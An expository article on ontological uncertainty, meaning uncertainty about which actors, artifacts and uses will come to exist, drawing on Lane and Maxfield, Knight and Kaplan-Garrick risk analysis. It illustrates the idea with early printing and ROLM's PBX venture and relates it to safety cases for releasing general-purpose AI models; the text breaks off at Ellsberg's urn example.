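# Ontological uncertainty: not knowing which actors, artifacts and uses will come to exist

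## Uncertainty about outcomes and uncertainty about what will exist

Ontological uncertainty is uncertainty about which kinds of people, organizations, products and practices will come to exist, and how they will interact. David Lane and Robert Maxfield gave the term this sense in their work on innovation. It differs from the more familiar case in which someone knows what could happen but not which possibility will occur. A roulette player, for example, can name every slot where the ball might stop. A European grocer in 1950 wondering what sort of business would be taking customers away in 1975 could name some candidates, but not those nobody had thought of yet.

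Most formal methods for dealing with danger begin with a possibility list, the set of outcomes that an analyst can state beforehand. Decision theorists call it a state space or an outcome space. These methods therefore suit a gambler, who knows the possible outcomes, better than a grocer, who doesn't know all of them. Companies generally begin with such a list too when they assess a new AI model before releasing it to the public, so ontological uncertainty, a concept from the study of innovation, is also relevant to AI safety.

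### How ordinary risk analysis works

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer to "what can happen?" is a scenario, s. The analyst attaches to it a probability, p, and a measure of the damage, x, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

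R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

The scenarios are categories of events. "Pipe break," for example, covers breaks of many sizes. The analyst has to define the categories so that no event falls into two of them.

*The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) illustrates one triplet with a fire or explosion that has a likelihood of 0.01 percent and would cost $100,000 and injure two people. We can treat 0.01 percent as the chance of a fire in a small workshop over one year, leave the injuries aside for now, and add a second, milder scenario.

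| Scenario | Chance in a year | Loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire or explosion | 0.01% | $100,000 | $10 |
| Small spill | 1% | $1,000 | $10 |
| Neither | 98.99% | $0 | $0 |

A sprinkler that prevents the fire costs $15 a year, and so does a tray that prevents the spill. Each would save only $10 a year on average, so neither pays for itself. But if a $100,000 loss would bankrupt the owner, they may well buy the sprinkler, though they have no such reason to buy the tray. The two injuries are another reason to buy the sprinkler. This is why Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence", which treats the fire and the spill as equal. They wanted the decision-maker to see the probability and the consequence side by side.

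The last row of the table depends on the assumption that anything the owner has not thought of would cause no loss. The three chances add up to 100 percent, so anything else falls under "neither", where the loss is zero.

Current practice follows the same order. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2025) says the first task is to identify a set of failure scenarios as complete as knowledge of the problem allows. The analyst works with classes of scenarios, because adding detail to each one would produce too many to manage. The next task is to assign probabilities. Where statistics are lacking, the analyst can use Bayesian probabilities, which express a degree of belief based on all the available evidence, including expert judgment. The analyst can therefore assign a probability to an event that has never happened, but only if somebody has thought of it and listed it.

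### Risk and uncertainty in Knight

The American economist Frank Knight made the best-known attempt to mark the limits of such calculation in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921). He wanted to explain why businesses earn profits when competition ought to push prices down to costs, and he attributed profit to the part of the future that nobody can calculate. Calculation is possible, he argued, if people know all the alternatives and can accurately determine the probability of each. They can do this for a perfect die by reasoning alone, but for fires they need statistics. No one can tell whether a given building will burn, yet an insurer that covers thousands of buildings can predict the total loss fairly well. Similarly, a champagne producer loses a nearly constant share of bottles to bursting and treats the loss as a fixed cost, like labor.

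A manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging a factory, by contrast, has no group of similar cases from which to take a frequency, because the decision is so unlike others. The manufacturer can make an estimate, and even form an opinion of how good it is, but cannot measure the chance that it is wrong. Knight used the word "risk" only for cases where that chance can be measured, and "uncertainty" for cases where it cannot.

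Someone facing Knight's uncertainty may still know every possible outcome, although people often take it to be the extreme form of not knowing. Another of Knight's examples is an urn of red and black balls. One man knows that there are three red balls to every black one. A second man knows only that the urn holds both colors, and if he has to bet, he can do no better than treat the chances as equal. The second man doesn't know the probabilities, but like the first, he knows that any ball drawn will be red or black. He can also estimate the probabilities by drawing some balls and counting each color.

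Economists now call this kind of ignorance "ambiguity". Dow (2016), in *Uncertainty*, points out that research on ambiguity assumes that people could in principle find out the missing probabilities and that they can list all the possible outcomes. Dow refers readers to David Dequech's typology for the many other meanings of "uncertainty".

Scholars disagree about whether Knight himself made that assumption. Dow thinks Knight's uncertainty arguably belongs with ambiguity. Witt (2009), in *Propositions about novelty*, counts the uncertainty that comes from novelty as Knightian. Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024), in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, draw on Knight's unpublished notes and letters as well as his book, and conclude that true uncertainty, for Knight, means that the set of possibilities is itself unknowable. They infer this from how he classified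 probability judgments and from his belief that the world is partly undetermined.

Knight's explicit distinction only partly supports them, because it depends on whether anyone can group a case with enough similar ones to measure a frequency. Nobody can do that for the manufacturer's expansion, even if the manufacturer has already listed every possible result. But Knight did add, "for completeness", a further factor, which was occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment. Whichever reading is right, a person can be unable to measure an outcome's probability and still be able to name the outcome.

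### Outcomes that nobody can name

Witt uses a state lottery as an example of a complete list of possible outcomes. A machine draws six balls out of 49, which gives 13,983,816 possible draws, and someone could list them all in advance. If the machine is fair, each is equally likely. Ticket buyers can't predict the next draw, but it will be one of those on the list.

Witt's example on the other side comes from retailing. In the 1960s American convenience-store chains such as 7-Eleven began to sell gasoline. About ten years later gas stations in Europe began to sell convenience goods, because they were open when other shops were closed. Witt separates two steps in how such a novelty appears. In the first, somebody combines existing elements, here shops, fuel and long opening hours. In the second, somebody sees what the combination means, here a new way to run a shop. A computer can produce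 millions of combinations, but Witt argues that the second step takes a human mind and that nobody fully understands how it works. He concludes that if the meaning of a result is unknown beforehand, the analyst cannot specify the state space that a probability measure requires.

Ontological uncertainty is a worse problem than a probability that is hard to estimate. Probability theory assigns numbers to the members of a set, so the set must be specified first. An outcome outside the set has no probability at all, which is different from having a low probability or a probability of zero. The 1950 grocer who left gas stations off the list of future rivals did so because the possibility never came to mind, not because it seemed unlikely. This is a mild case, since everything involved was already familiar and an imaginative grocer might have thought of it.

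A list can also fall short simply because the person making it doesn't know about something that already exists. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who would have said that reaching into his mailbox wasn't risky, because he didn't know that some people had put a rattlesnake in it. He could have added the snake to his list after looking inside. Looking doesn't help with a product that nobody has made or a practice that nobody has started. According to Dow, John Maynard Keynes held that societies are full of such cases, because human creativity and changes in the structure of the economy prevent anyone from listing all the events that could occur.

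Risk analysts have long known that their lists of what could go wrong may have gaps. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American government analysis of nuclear power plants, complained that any list of accidents is finite while the number of possible accidents is infinite, and they worried about the accidents missing from the list. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this as a fair point about the method and gave two replies. The first was that the alternatives to nuclear power also have unlisted accidents, so the gap alone is no argument against reactors. The second was to add a row called "other" for everything the analyst has not thought of, and to estimate its probability from the fact that nothing of the kind has happened in all the years of operation so far.

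Adding the extra row makes the list logically complete and is more honest than the workshop owner's "neither", but it gives the owner little to work with. A triplet needs a loss as well as a probability, and Kaplan and Garrick's procedure estimates only how often "other" will occur. The owner also can't choose a precaution against "other", as one can install a sprinkler against fire.

### AI models, release and the safety case

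A general-purpose AI model can perform many different kinds of task. For example, the same large language model behind a chatbot can translate a letter, write a computer program and help a student with algebra. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the range of applications of the most capable such systems as wide and open-ended. A nuclear reactor's designers know what the owner will use it for, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model leaves users to decide most of what it is used for.

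A model is released when people other than its developer can use it or download its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Some developers keep the weights and give access through an interface to their own computers, so they can still watch how people use the model and can withdraw it. Others publish the weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run and alter the model, and these developers cannot take the weights back.

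Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways a system could lead to harm. A hazard is a source of danger, while risk includes the likelihood that the danger turns into damage. Kaplan and Garrick compare crossing the ocean in a rowboat with crossing it on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. The ocean is the same hazard for both, but the risk is very different. In their notation, a hazard is the set of triplets without the probabilities, which leaves the pairs (sᵢ, xᵢ). Hazard analysis therefore supplies the rows of the table, and later work on probabilities and safeguards can cover only those rows.

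A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. The practice developed in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s had led people to doubt that following fixed design rules was enough. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough"; in their example, the yearly probability that the AI system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence, such as test results, supports those claims. The scope gives the conditions under which the case holds, such as who will have access to the system and how long the case remains valid.

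Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe enough to release because hazards A, B and C are under control. This argument also needs the premise that A, B and C are the only hazards, or at least the only ones that could push the risk over the limit. That premise is a claim about a possibility list. Tests can support the claims about A, B and C, but they do not show that there is no D. If D arises from a product that somebody builds on the model two years after release, the conclusion will be false even if every test result was correct. The developer could instead claim only that the named hazards are under control, but that would leave open whether the model is safe.

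Buhl and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to assess every risk scenario individually for systems that developers release widely for open-ended use. In their sketch of a safety case, they instead argue that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tried, which covers many scenarios at once, including some that nobody has imagined. This argument still requires a list of the dangerous capabilities that the model must not have, though that list is shorter than a list of scenarios. It also requires a margin for improvement after release, so they allow for a year of expected gains from better prompts and from scaffolds, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory or a way to work in steps. For the remaining scenarios, they suggest that developers could narrow the scope to particular applications, and they ask developers to keep updating the case because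 people may modify a system or use it in ways that its developer did not expect.

After a developer releases a model, people discover things it can do, build products on it, connect it to other software, and form communities around uses the developer never planned. Are these developments cases of ontological uncertainty, or could a more careful analyst have listed them beforehand? Where they are cases of it, what can an analysis done before release still do about them?

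## Lane and Maxfield's concept of ontological uncertainty

Lane and Maxfield wanted a theory of how new products arise and how they change the people and companies around them. They first had to decide how much of this anyone could predict, and that question led them to the concept of ontological uncertainty. Lane worked at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia in Italy. Maxfield was an electrical engineer who had helped found ROLM, a California company that made military computers and later moved into telephone systems.

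### Truth, semantic and ontological uncertainty

In 1501 the Venetian printer Aldo Manuzio published Petrarch's Italian poems in a format small enough for a saddlebag or a pocket. Suppose he wondered beforehand whether the first printing would sell out within a year. He could state both possible answers and only had to wait to find out which was right. This is truth uncertainty, which means not knowing whether a proposition one can already state is true. In *Complexity and Innovation Dynamics*, Lane says that people in this position can list a logically complete set of consequences of their possible actions but don't know which will occur. He doesn't require the probabilities to be known, so truth uncertainty covers even the man who bet on Knight's urn without knowing the proportions.

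Now suppose a bookseller told a customer that the text of the new edition was "correct". Its editor, a young Venetian nobleman named Pietro Bembo, had tried to recover the words Petrarch wrote, working mainly from a manuscript in the poet's own hand. Earlier editors had felt free to change the words to suit current usage or another dialect. The customer might well not know which kind of correctness the bookseller meant. This is semantic uncertainty, or not knowing what a proposition means or what others mean by it. The customer might have resolved it by talking to the bookseller, but not by looking at sales figures.

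Finally, suppose Manuzio had asked what his small books would lead to. Over the next forty years or so, printers in Lyon used the format to make cheap books, publishers recruited peddlers to carry them into remote villages, and a few people began to live as professional authors. Some of the peddlers smuggled Protestant texts into France and Italy. In 1501 Manuzio could not have been unsure whether the sentence "peddlers will smuggle Protestant books" would turn out to be true, because there were no Protestants yet and he had no way of composing it. His uncertainty was ontological, because it concerned which kinds of people, products and practices would exist.

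### Why the consequences cannot be stated

Most of a book's effects depend on what other people do with it. Printers copy it, peddlers carry it, readers take it up or ignore it, and rulers may ban it. Whether the result is a success or a disaster depends on the standards by which people judge it. According to Lane, actors who face ontological uncertainty don't know who these other people and organizations will be or what criteria will apply. Both are "under construction" in the same processes in which the actors have to act. Because a description of a consequence would have to mention both, he concludes that the actors can't describe the possible consequences of what they do, much less predict which will occur.

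Bonifati (2015), in *The implications of the concept of exaptation*, restates the idea, emphasizing timing. Innovators have to act with a view to entities and relationships that do not yet exist, and the criteria of value needed to express the consequences do not yet exist either. A sentence such as "this publisher will harm that trade" has a subject, an object and a standard of harm, and on this account any of these may not yet exist when the publisher has to decide.

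Bembo's edition provides an example of the missing standard. In its introduction he proposed the Tuscan of Petrarch's time as the model for all writing in Italian. Others, including Machiavelli, then made rival proposals, but Bembo's had won by the 1530s. After that, writers took it for granted that good literature needed a language with a settled vocabulary and grammar. In 1500 nobody could have asked how well a book would meet the standard for literary Italian, because no standard had been agreed on.

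Bonifati points out that people facing ontological uncertainty still have purposes and choose a direction, but they have no guarantee of achieving what they intended. He also connects the concept to Keynes, who called knowledge "uncertain" where there is no scientific basis for calculating a probability.

Taken literally, Lane's conclusion is too strong, because Manuzio could have listed many possible consequences of publishing the Petrarch, such as poor sales, good sales, a rival's copy or a ruler's ban. But he could not have listed them all, because some would have required words for things that did not yet exist. This weaker reading fits Lane's definition of truth uncertainty, in which a complete set of consequences marks the ordinary case. Adding a catch-all row like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" would have made Manuzio's list formally complete without identifying the missing consequences.

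### Worlds that produce new kinds of things

Philosophers use the word "ontology" for the study of what exists. Lane uses it for a choice that every scientist makes, usually without noticing, about what kinds of things make up the part of the world under study. His own choice has three components. There are entities, such as printers, readers and books. They have properties. And there are "interaction modalities", the rules for which entities can interact with which, and for what changes in them as a result. Lane gives no formula, but we can write such a world at time t as

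W(t) = {E(t), P(t), M(t)}

where E is the set of kinds of entity, P the set of kinds of property and M the set of rules for interaction.

Chess fits this scheme. E contains six kinds of piece, P includes each piece's position, and M is the rules of movement and capture. Play changes the positions and removes pieces from the board, and players can invent new strategies, but E and M stay the same. In the worlds that interest Lane, interactions can add new members to E, P and M. For example, when the first printing firm, Fust and Schoeffer, started looking for customers, its interactions with strangers led to a new kind of artifact, the printed advertisement. An analyst who lists the possibilities at time t from the contents of E(t), P(t) and M(t) will leave out every outcome that involves a kind of thing that appears later.

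Lane argues that the leading styles of economic theory do not allow for such additions. Standard econometric models, which economists fit to statistical data, consist of variables rather than interacting entities. General equilibrium theory contains firms, households and markets, but it does not represent their interactions explicitly or allow new kinds of entity to emerge. Game theory represents interactions explicitly, and the theory of repeated games lets new strategies emerge, but the players, like the chess players, cannot create new rules.

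But people can imagine things that do not exist yet, as engineers do when they describe a machine before anyone builds it, and as Bonifati's innovators have to do. So the fact that interactions produce new kinds of things doesn't by itself show that nobody can list them in advance. Lane gives two further reasons for thinking that nobody can. First, there are too many possible combinations, since different people with different tasks will use a new artifact together with many others. Second, an artifact's designers do not share the experience of everyone who will use it, or those users' ideas of what things are for. Both reasons concern uses, and the biologist Stuart Kauffman argues more generally that no one can list the uses of even a simple object.

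### Old things with new functions

An attributed function is what people take an artifact to be for. It can change while the artifact stays the same, and much of Lane's theory depends on this. He borrows the word "exaptation" from biology to describe an existing thing taking on a new function. Gould and Vrba coined it for features that help an organism survive but that natural selection did not shape for that purpose. Feathers, for example, first kept animals warm, and birds later used them to fly.

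*Accelerated innovation through repurposing* gives the examples of audio compact discs, which became a storage medium for computer data, and medicines that turn out to treat a second condition. Bonifati collects several others. Edison invented the phonograph in 1877 as a dictating machine, but its first major use was to play popular music in jukeboxes. Patent lawyers at Bell thought the laser would have no commercial application in telecommunications. Heinrich Hertz built an instrument to test Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic waves, and Guglielmo Marconi used it as the starting point for a wireless telegraph that let ships communicate with each other and with the shore. When Marconi founded his company in 1897, it wasn't clear which markets the telegraph would serve. The British army and navy were the first customers. Other people later used the technology to transmit sound, which led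 to the radiotelephone and broadcasting.

By Bonifati's definition, an exaptation has occurred only when the idea of a new use leads to something new, such as a product or an organization. This usually takes further inventions and new relationships among producers and customers. The laser, for example, became important in telecommunications only once optical fibers were available.

Bonifati also distinguishes a function that is new only to the thing that acquires it from one that did not exist before. Communication at a distance was new to Hertz's instrument, but the wired telegraph already provided it. Flight with feathers did not exist as a function until feathered animals flew. A well-informed observer in 1890 could have gone through the known functions of other devices and asked whether Hertz's waves might serve any of them. That search could have turned up telegraphy, but not a function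 that no device yet had. Bonifati thinks that both kinds of novelty occur in exaptation, so an example of exaptation is not necessarily an example of something nobody could have named.

### Exaptive bootstrapping in early printing

Lane distinguishes inventions that perform an existing function "better-faster-cheaper" from inventions that perform a new one. Printing with movable type began as the first sort, because Johannes Gutenberg's workshop could copy a text more quickly and cheaply than scribes could. But it soon created problems that scribes did not have. Scribes had produced almost every manuscript to order, while a printer had to buy the paper for more than a hundred copies before selling any. Johann Fust, a financier, and Peter Schoeffer, Gutenberg's former assistant, ran the first printing firm, in Mainz. They had one important client, the archdiocese, and believed they could sell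 extra copies of its books to other buyers if they could reach them.

Lane uses what happened next to illustrate "exaptive bootstrapping", a five-stage cycle. The last stage produces a new artifact, which can start the cycle again. He calls the resulting chain of changes an innovation cascade.

| Stage | What happens | The Mainz firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People design a new kind of artifact to serve some function | The printed book |
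| 2 | They reorganize in order to spread its use | The firm hires traveling representatives |
| 3 | New patterns of interaction form around the artifact | The representatives stop in towns, where they have to make themselves and their books known |
| 4 | Participants or observers see a new function in these interactions | The firm realizes that printing can also help to sell its books |
| 5 | Someone designs a new artifact to serve that function | The printed advertisement |

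The exaptation occurs between the third and fourth stages, when somebody notices that existing things could do more than people had wanted from them. In its earliest surviving advertisement, a single sheet from 1469, the firm listed the books for sale and invited buyers "to come to the dwelling place written in below". A representative wrote in the name of the inn by hand, since it changed from town to town. The firm also noted on the sheet that the books used the same type, so the sheet served as a sample of the goods. Other sellers then adopted the idea of circulating product information in print, and printed catalogs soon became common.

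This case shows clearly how the stages connect, but it is weak evidence that the result was unforeseeable. Printers who needed to tell strangers about their books already owned presses, and a thoughtful observer in 1455 might have suggested using them to print advertisements. What happened to Manuzio's small books is a better example of an unforeseeable result.

Manuzio was a humanist scholar who moved to Venice in the 1490s to print Greek philosophy and science. By 1500 his large, handsome Greek volumes were selling too slowly to repay the investment. Other printers sold the Latin classics as heavy books, with commentary surrounding the text. Manuzio imagined busy, educated men who would rather read the ancient authors directly in a spare moment. He planned a series of small volumes for them, without commentary and in a new italic type that he found more pleasing and intimate. Bembo persuaded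 him to include works in Italian, though Manuzio had little interest in them. The Petrarch was the third book in the series, after a Virgil and a Horace.

The first volumes were a great success, and printers in Lyon copied them immediately. Manuzio had designed the format for comfortable and dignified reading, but the Lyon printers saw that it could also save paper, an idea foreign to his way of thinking. Italic type fits more characters on a line than equally readable ordinary type, and the small pages fitted more characters on a given area of paper. The printers added lines to each page, used poorer paper and ink, and sold books at record low prices. This exaptation gave the format a new use while hardly changing the artifact.

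Lane does not number the events that followed by stage, but they fit his stages fairly well. The cheap book was a new artifact. Publishers reorganized to distribute it, recruiting the men of whole mountain villages as peddlers. New readers appeared, such as tradesmen who studied how-to books and professional people who copied the style of published letters. Publishers noticed what these readers might want and commissioned more of it, including puzzle books and guides to treating common illnesses at home. By 1540, professional authors were making a living, usually a precarious one, by supplying such texts. Small books were also easy to hide in clothing, so the same peddlers could carry Protestant writings past the authorities.

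In Lane's account, new attributed functions come out of what he calls generative relationships, in which people who differ in important ways work toward similar ends. Manuzio and Bembo had such a relationship. Partners like these eventually discover that they understand the same things differently. If they discuss the difference instead of avoiding it, semantic uncertainty usually grows at first, because each question casts doubt on more of their assumptions. The discussion may then produce a way of seeing an artifact that neither had before. Nobody can predict this new view in detail, but Lane thinks people can judge a relationship's potential to produce such views, and he bases much of his practical advice on that.

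### ROLM and the complex foresight horizon

Lane and Maxfield used a related idea, the foresight horizon, in *Foresight, Complexity, and Strategy* (1995), ten years before their main article on ontological uncertainty. A strategist's foresight horizon is how far ahead, and how much, he believes he can foresee. They call the horizon complex when the structure of a firm's world is changing rapidly, with one change setting off others, and people are unsure how to interpret the actors and artifacts in it. Their example is ROLM's entry in 1975 into the market for private branch exchanges (PBXs), the switching systems that connect an organization's telephones to each other and to the public network.

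In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Robert (Bob) Maxfield* (2004), Maxfield said that until 1968 Americans could get a PBX, or even a telephone, only from the telephone company. By his account, the federal regulator then ruled that customers could buy their own equipment and attach it to the network. AT&T, which dominated the industry, warned that this would bring the system down. A new "interconnect industry" grew up to sell telephones, answering machines, fax machines and PBXs.

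By 1973 ROLM was selling $3–4 million of military computers a year, and its managers feared that the armed services would standardize on another company's machine. They had also just installed an electromechanical PBX that filled a closet. They decided to build a computer-controlled one that would handle voices as digital signals. In the fall they showed the board two telephones working at opposite ends of a laboratory and presented a business plan. Under the plan, ROLM would put all its profits for a year and a half into the project, and after about two years it might sell $5–6 million of PBXs. Two venture capitalists who attended without a vote were appalled that a small, profitable company wanted to compete with AT&T. The board approved the plan unanimously, and ROLM shipped the first production units in April 1975.

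Much of the uncertainty in this story was truth uncertainty. The managers could state a sales target but did not know if they would reach it, and the investors could name the competitor they feared. The product was already familiar, since PBXs existed. Ambiguity is easier to find in Lane and Maxfield's description. The founders saw a PBX as largely a computer, and Maxfield remembered thinking that computer experts would find telephony easy. The investors saw a military supplier straying into the telephone business. Both descriptions were accurate, and the choice between them affected who counted as a competitor and which skills mattered.

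The regulator's ruling is a better example of ontological uncertainty than ROLM's decision. Before 1968 there was no interconnect industry for ROLM to join, and a company planning in 1965 could not have known what sorts of firms would sell office telephone systems ten years later. But the company could have guessed that the rules might change, just as a good guesser in Mainz might have thought of printed advertisements.

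A foresight horizon depends on the strategist's beliefs, which may be wrong. A manager can feel sure about the next five years while the relevant actors are still forming, or feel lost in a world that is quite stable. Ontological uncertainty concerns what has yet to come into being, so a firm can face it even when it is fully confident in its forecasts.

### A theory of innovation without predictions

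Lane wants to explain why the variety of human products has grown so much. He estimates that our ancestors had essentially one kind of artifact three million years ago and perhaps several hundred kinds fifty thousand years ago. Someone in New York today can choose among about ten billion bar-coded items. He asks how new types of artifact arise, how they spread into people's lives, how the resulting patterns of interaction produce new organizations, and how new patterns arise in turn. His main answer is exaptive bootstrapping, in which each cycle leaves behind new artifacts and organizations that can set off further cycles.

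Lane argues that a theory can explain parts of the innovation process without predicting what comes out of it, although many scientists expect a theory to yield predictions they can check. He points out that if a theory could predict innovations, people could consult it instead of innovating, a conclusion he calls silly. His more serious reason for not trying to predict innovations is ontological uncertainty. A forecaster has to choose a variable before predicting its value, and in 1501 nobody could have chosen "number of professional authors in 1540". The more Lane and his colleagues thought about this, the less they wanted to predict any quantity.

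They settled on a different goal, a theory that supplies the smallest set of entities, properties and rules needed to tell the story of an innovation "in a causally convincing way". Lane accepts that this raises the question of who must find the story convincing, and he answers that each theory must specify the community that uses it. Members of that community can judge the theory by how deeply its stories explain single episodes, how many different episodes it covers, and how convincing the stories are. He adds a check using computer models in which simulated actors follow only the theory's rules. If the same patterns emerge, the rules are enough to produce them, though this does not show that they did so in sixteenth-century Venice.

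The storytelling is a weaker check on the theory. Lane says that a historical narrative tests the theory by exposing gaps, which the theorist then repairs. This can improve the theory, but it doesn't compare it with its rivals. For example, Lane plots the number of small-format books in Italian and finds a steep rise between 1500 and 1545. He concedes that the curve may resemble the S-shaped curves of diffusion theorists, who explain how a fixed innovation spreads through a population. He thinks diffusion is the wrong explanation because the books, the readers and the trade were all changing while the numbers rose. His account of those changes is persuasive, but the curve fits both theories, and he doesn't derive any claim from his own theory that a diffusion theorist would have to deny.

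Lane and Maxfield also chose their cases in hindsight. Lane picked episodes he already knew had momentous results, and Maxfield wrote about a company he had helped to found. Lane says that no one could have foreseen the patterns that followed from Manuzio's books. This is hard to dispute for the Protestant smuggling but less obvious for the cheap copies. The story describes what Manuzio had in mind but includes no forecasts by the printers around him, and somebody in the trade may have seen the savings in paper at once.

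Later work by others has not filled this gap. Niosi and McKelvey (2018), in *Relating business model innovations and innovation cascades*, find Lane's cascades useful for understanding biotechnology. They say that the idea spread slowly, probably because it first appeared in working papers and conference proceedings, and they trace it to Joseph Schumpeter's *Business Cycles*, in which railroads create a demand for cheap steel and also give rise to the modern corporation. They argue that cascades have become more frequent and are hard to predict, and say that they use biotechnology to illustrate this argument. The patent counts they cite rise from 74 in eleven countries in 1980 to almost 11,000 in forty-nine countries in 2013. This is evidence of far more inventive activity in more places, but a patent count doesn't measure whether anyone foresaw the inventions.

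Researchers have studied exaptation more systematically. Earlier empirical studies looked at the organizations involved, while *Technology as a Complex Exaptive System* (Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing, 2016) looks at features of the invention itself, such as its technological complexity. Such studies can show when people are likely to find a second use for a technology, but not that the use was impossible to name beforehand, because the record of a new use looks the same whether or not someone had thought of it years earlier.

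To find that out, a researcher would need to know what people expected at the time. ROLM's 1973 business plan is the right sort of document, and Maxfield told the Computer History Museum that he still had it somewhere. With a collection of such plans from both failed and successful ventures, researchers could compare what the planners listed with what later appeared, then count how many of the omitted things already existed, how many were new uses that an outsider had already suggested, and how many nobody had described at all.

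## How it differs from ignorance of existing facts

The man who didn't think of a rattlesnake in his mailbox and Manuzio, who didn't think of Protestant book smugglers, both had incomplete lists of possibilities. The omissions would have felt the same to them, because neither was thinking about what he had left out. But the snake already existed, while the smugglers did not exist yet.

### What a roulette player can fail to imagine

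Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, offer a way to sort such omissions, starting from a distinction that Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made famous at a 2002 news briefing. A "known unknown" is a gap in knowledge that a person is aware of, such as who will win the next soccer World Cup, while an "unknown unknown" is one the person isn't aware of.

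Each gap has a set of "hypothetical values", all the answers that someone in the relevant community could conceivably take to be true. For the World Cup, they include Brazil, Germany and Algeria. Faulkner and colleagues ask whether each value is possible given how the world is, whether the person has consciously imagined it and, if so, whether the person regards it as possible.

The main example is roulette. A European wheel has pockets numbered 0 to 36, and an American wheel also has a 00. Depending on the wheel and the player, 00 can fall into any of six categories.

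| Wheel in use | Player | Status of 00 |
|---|---|---|
| American | Recognizes the wheel | Possible, and the player knows it |
| American | Knows both types but takes this one for European | Possible, but the player has dismissed it |
| American | Has only ever heard of European wheels | Possible, but the player has never imagined it |
| European | Takes the wheel for American | Impossible, but the player expects it might come up |
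| European | Knows both types and recognizes this one | Impossible, and the player knows it |
| European | Has only ever heard of European wheels | Impossible, and the player has never imagined it |

A person's possibility list consists of the values they have imagined and consider possible. A roulette player's list for an American wheel can lack 00 because the player dismissed it or never thought of it. Europeans had thought of black swans but dismissed them, treating the bird as a byword for the impossible. In the late seventeenth century, a Dutch party under Willem de Vlamingh came across black swans in Western Australia, where they had been living all along.

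Faulkner and colleagues point out that once a matter is determined, only one value is genuinely possible, however many a person can imagine. The roulette wheel in front of a player is either European or American, and the player can find out which by looking at it. The next spin of a fair American wheel has 38 possible results, if it really is a matter of chance. The player can see what those results are by looking at the wheel, but can't see which number will win.

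The wording of a question also affects how much a list can miss. In 1937 Keynes gave examples of matters that nobody could calculate, including the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years later and the position of private owners of wealth in 1970. The question about war has two possible answers, and nobody is likely to overlook either. The price of copper is a number, so the worst an analyst can do is choose too narrow a range. The question about wealth is open-ended and concerns a complicated system decades ahead, which leaves far more room for possibilities that nobody has imagined. An analyst could reword it as "Will the position of the wealthy change in some unexpected way?", which has only two answers, but this would be no more informative than Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other".

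The player who has never heard of 00 is still better off than Manuzio was, because the croupier could explain it. Faulkner and colleagues define hypothetical values by what members of a community could conceive of, so on a strict reading their scheme excludes outcomes that nobody could conceive of. They clearly want to cover such outcomes, since they mention the products that a major scientific advance might lead to in ten years. But their category of values that a person has not imagined includes both things that one person missed and things that nobody alive could have described.

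### Two tests

We can distinguish ontological uncertainty from other kinds of ignorance by asking whether the matter already had an answer at the time, and whether anyone could have stated that answer using the concepts then available. Venice in 1501 provides an example of each combination.

| | Someone could have stated it | Nobody could have stated it |
|---|---|---|
| **It already had an answer** | Whether a manuscript of Petrarch's poems was in his own hand | That a bacterium causes plague |
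| **It had no answer yet** | Whether the small Petrarch would sell out within a year | That peddlers would smuggle Protestant books |

Only the smuggling is a case of ontological uncertainty in Lane and Maxfield's sense, which concerns the kinds of things that will come to exist. The questions about the manuscript and the sales are both cases of truth uncertainty, though one is about the past and the other about the future. Venetians lacked the concept of a plague bacterium, but that did not make their uncertainty ontological, because the bacterium already existed and was killing people. A Venetian with a good microscope could have seen it, though he would have needed a new word for it.

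People can also be uncertain about a new kind of thing they can already name. In 1850 anyone could ask whether engineers would ever build a heavier-than-air flying machine. The question was clear even though the machine did not exist, so this was truth uncertainty about a future artifact. Frequent-flyer programs are a better candidate for ontological uncertainty in 1850, because they depend on airlines, fares and competition for passengers that nobody yet had reason to think about.

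Determinism poses a problem for the first test. If the present state of the universe fixes everything that happens afterward, then in 1501 there was already an answer to what the peddlers would carry. The test can still work if it requires an existing thing or past event that a person could have examined to get the answer or, in mathematics, a proof that a person could have found. The plague bacterium meets this condition, but what peddlers would carry decades later does not, because working it out would have required knowledge of the state of the whole world and unlimited powers of calculation.

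The second test depends on how much detail the statement has to contain. The Church had pursued heretics for centuries, so a Venetian official in 1501 could have said, "Heretics may smuggle small books," but not "Protestants may." The vaguer sentence might have been enough for an official deciding whether to restrict small books, but it would not have been enough for a theologian who wanted to know which doctrines he would have to answer. It therefore makes sense to count an outcome as statable if people could have described it closely enough to affect the decision they faced, so the same outcome can be statable for one person's purposes and not for another's.

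A single development can involve both kinds of ignorance. In 1890, radio waves could already carry a voice, although no one had made them do so. But there was no fact yet about which companies would broadcast, who would listen at home or how the programs would make money. What an AI model can do and what people will do with it may likewise be two different kinds of question.

### Information that does not exist yet

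The Brazilian economist David Dequech similarly distinguishes information that somebody could obtain from information that does not exist. In *Fundamental uncertainty and ambiguity*, Dequech (2000) uses "ambiguity", as Dow does, for missing probabilities that people could in principle find out.

The standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second holds 100 balls that are red or black in an unknown proportion. Many people who stand to win a prize for drawing red would rather draw from the first urn. If their choices reveal the probabilities they believe in, then for the second urn

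P(red) < ½

When the prize is for drawing black, the same people still prefer the first urn, so for the second urn they must also believe

P(black) < ½

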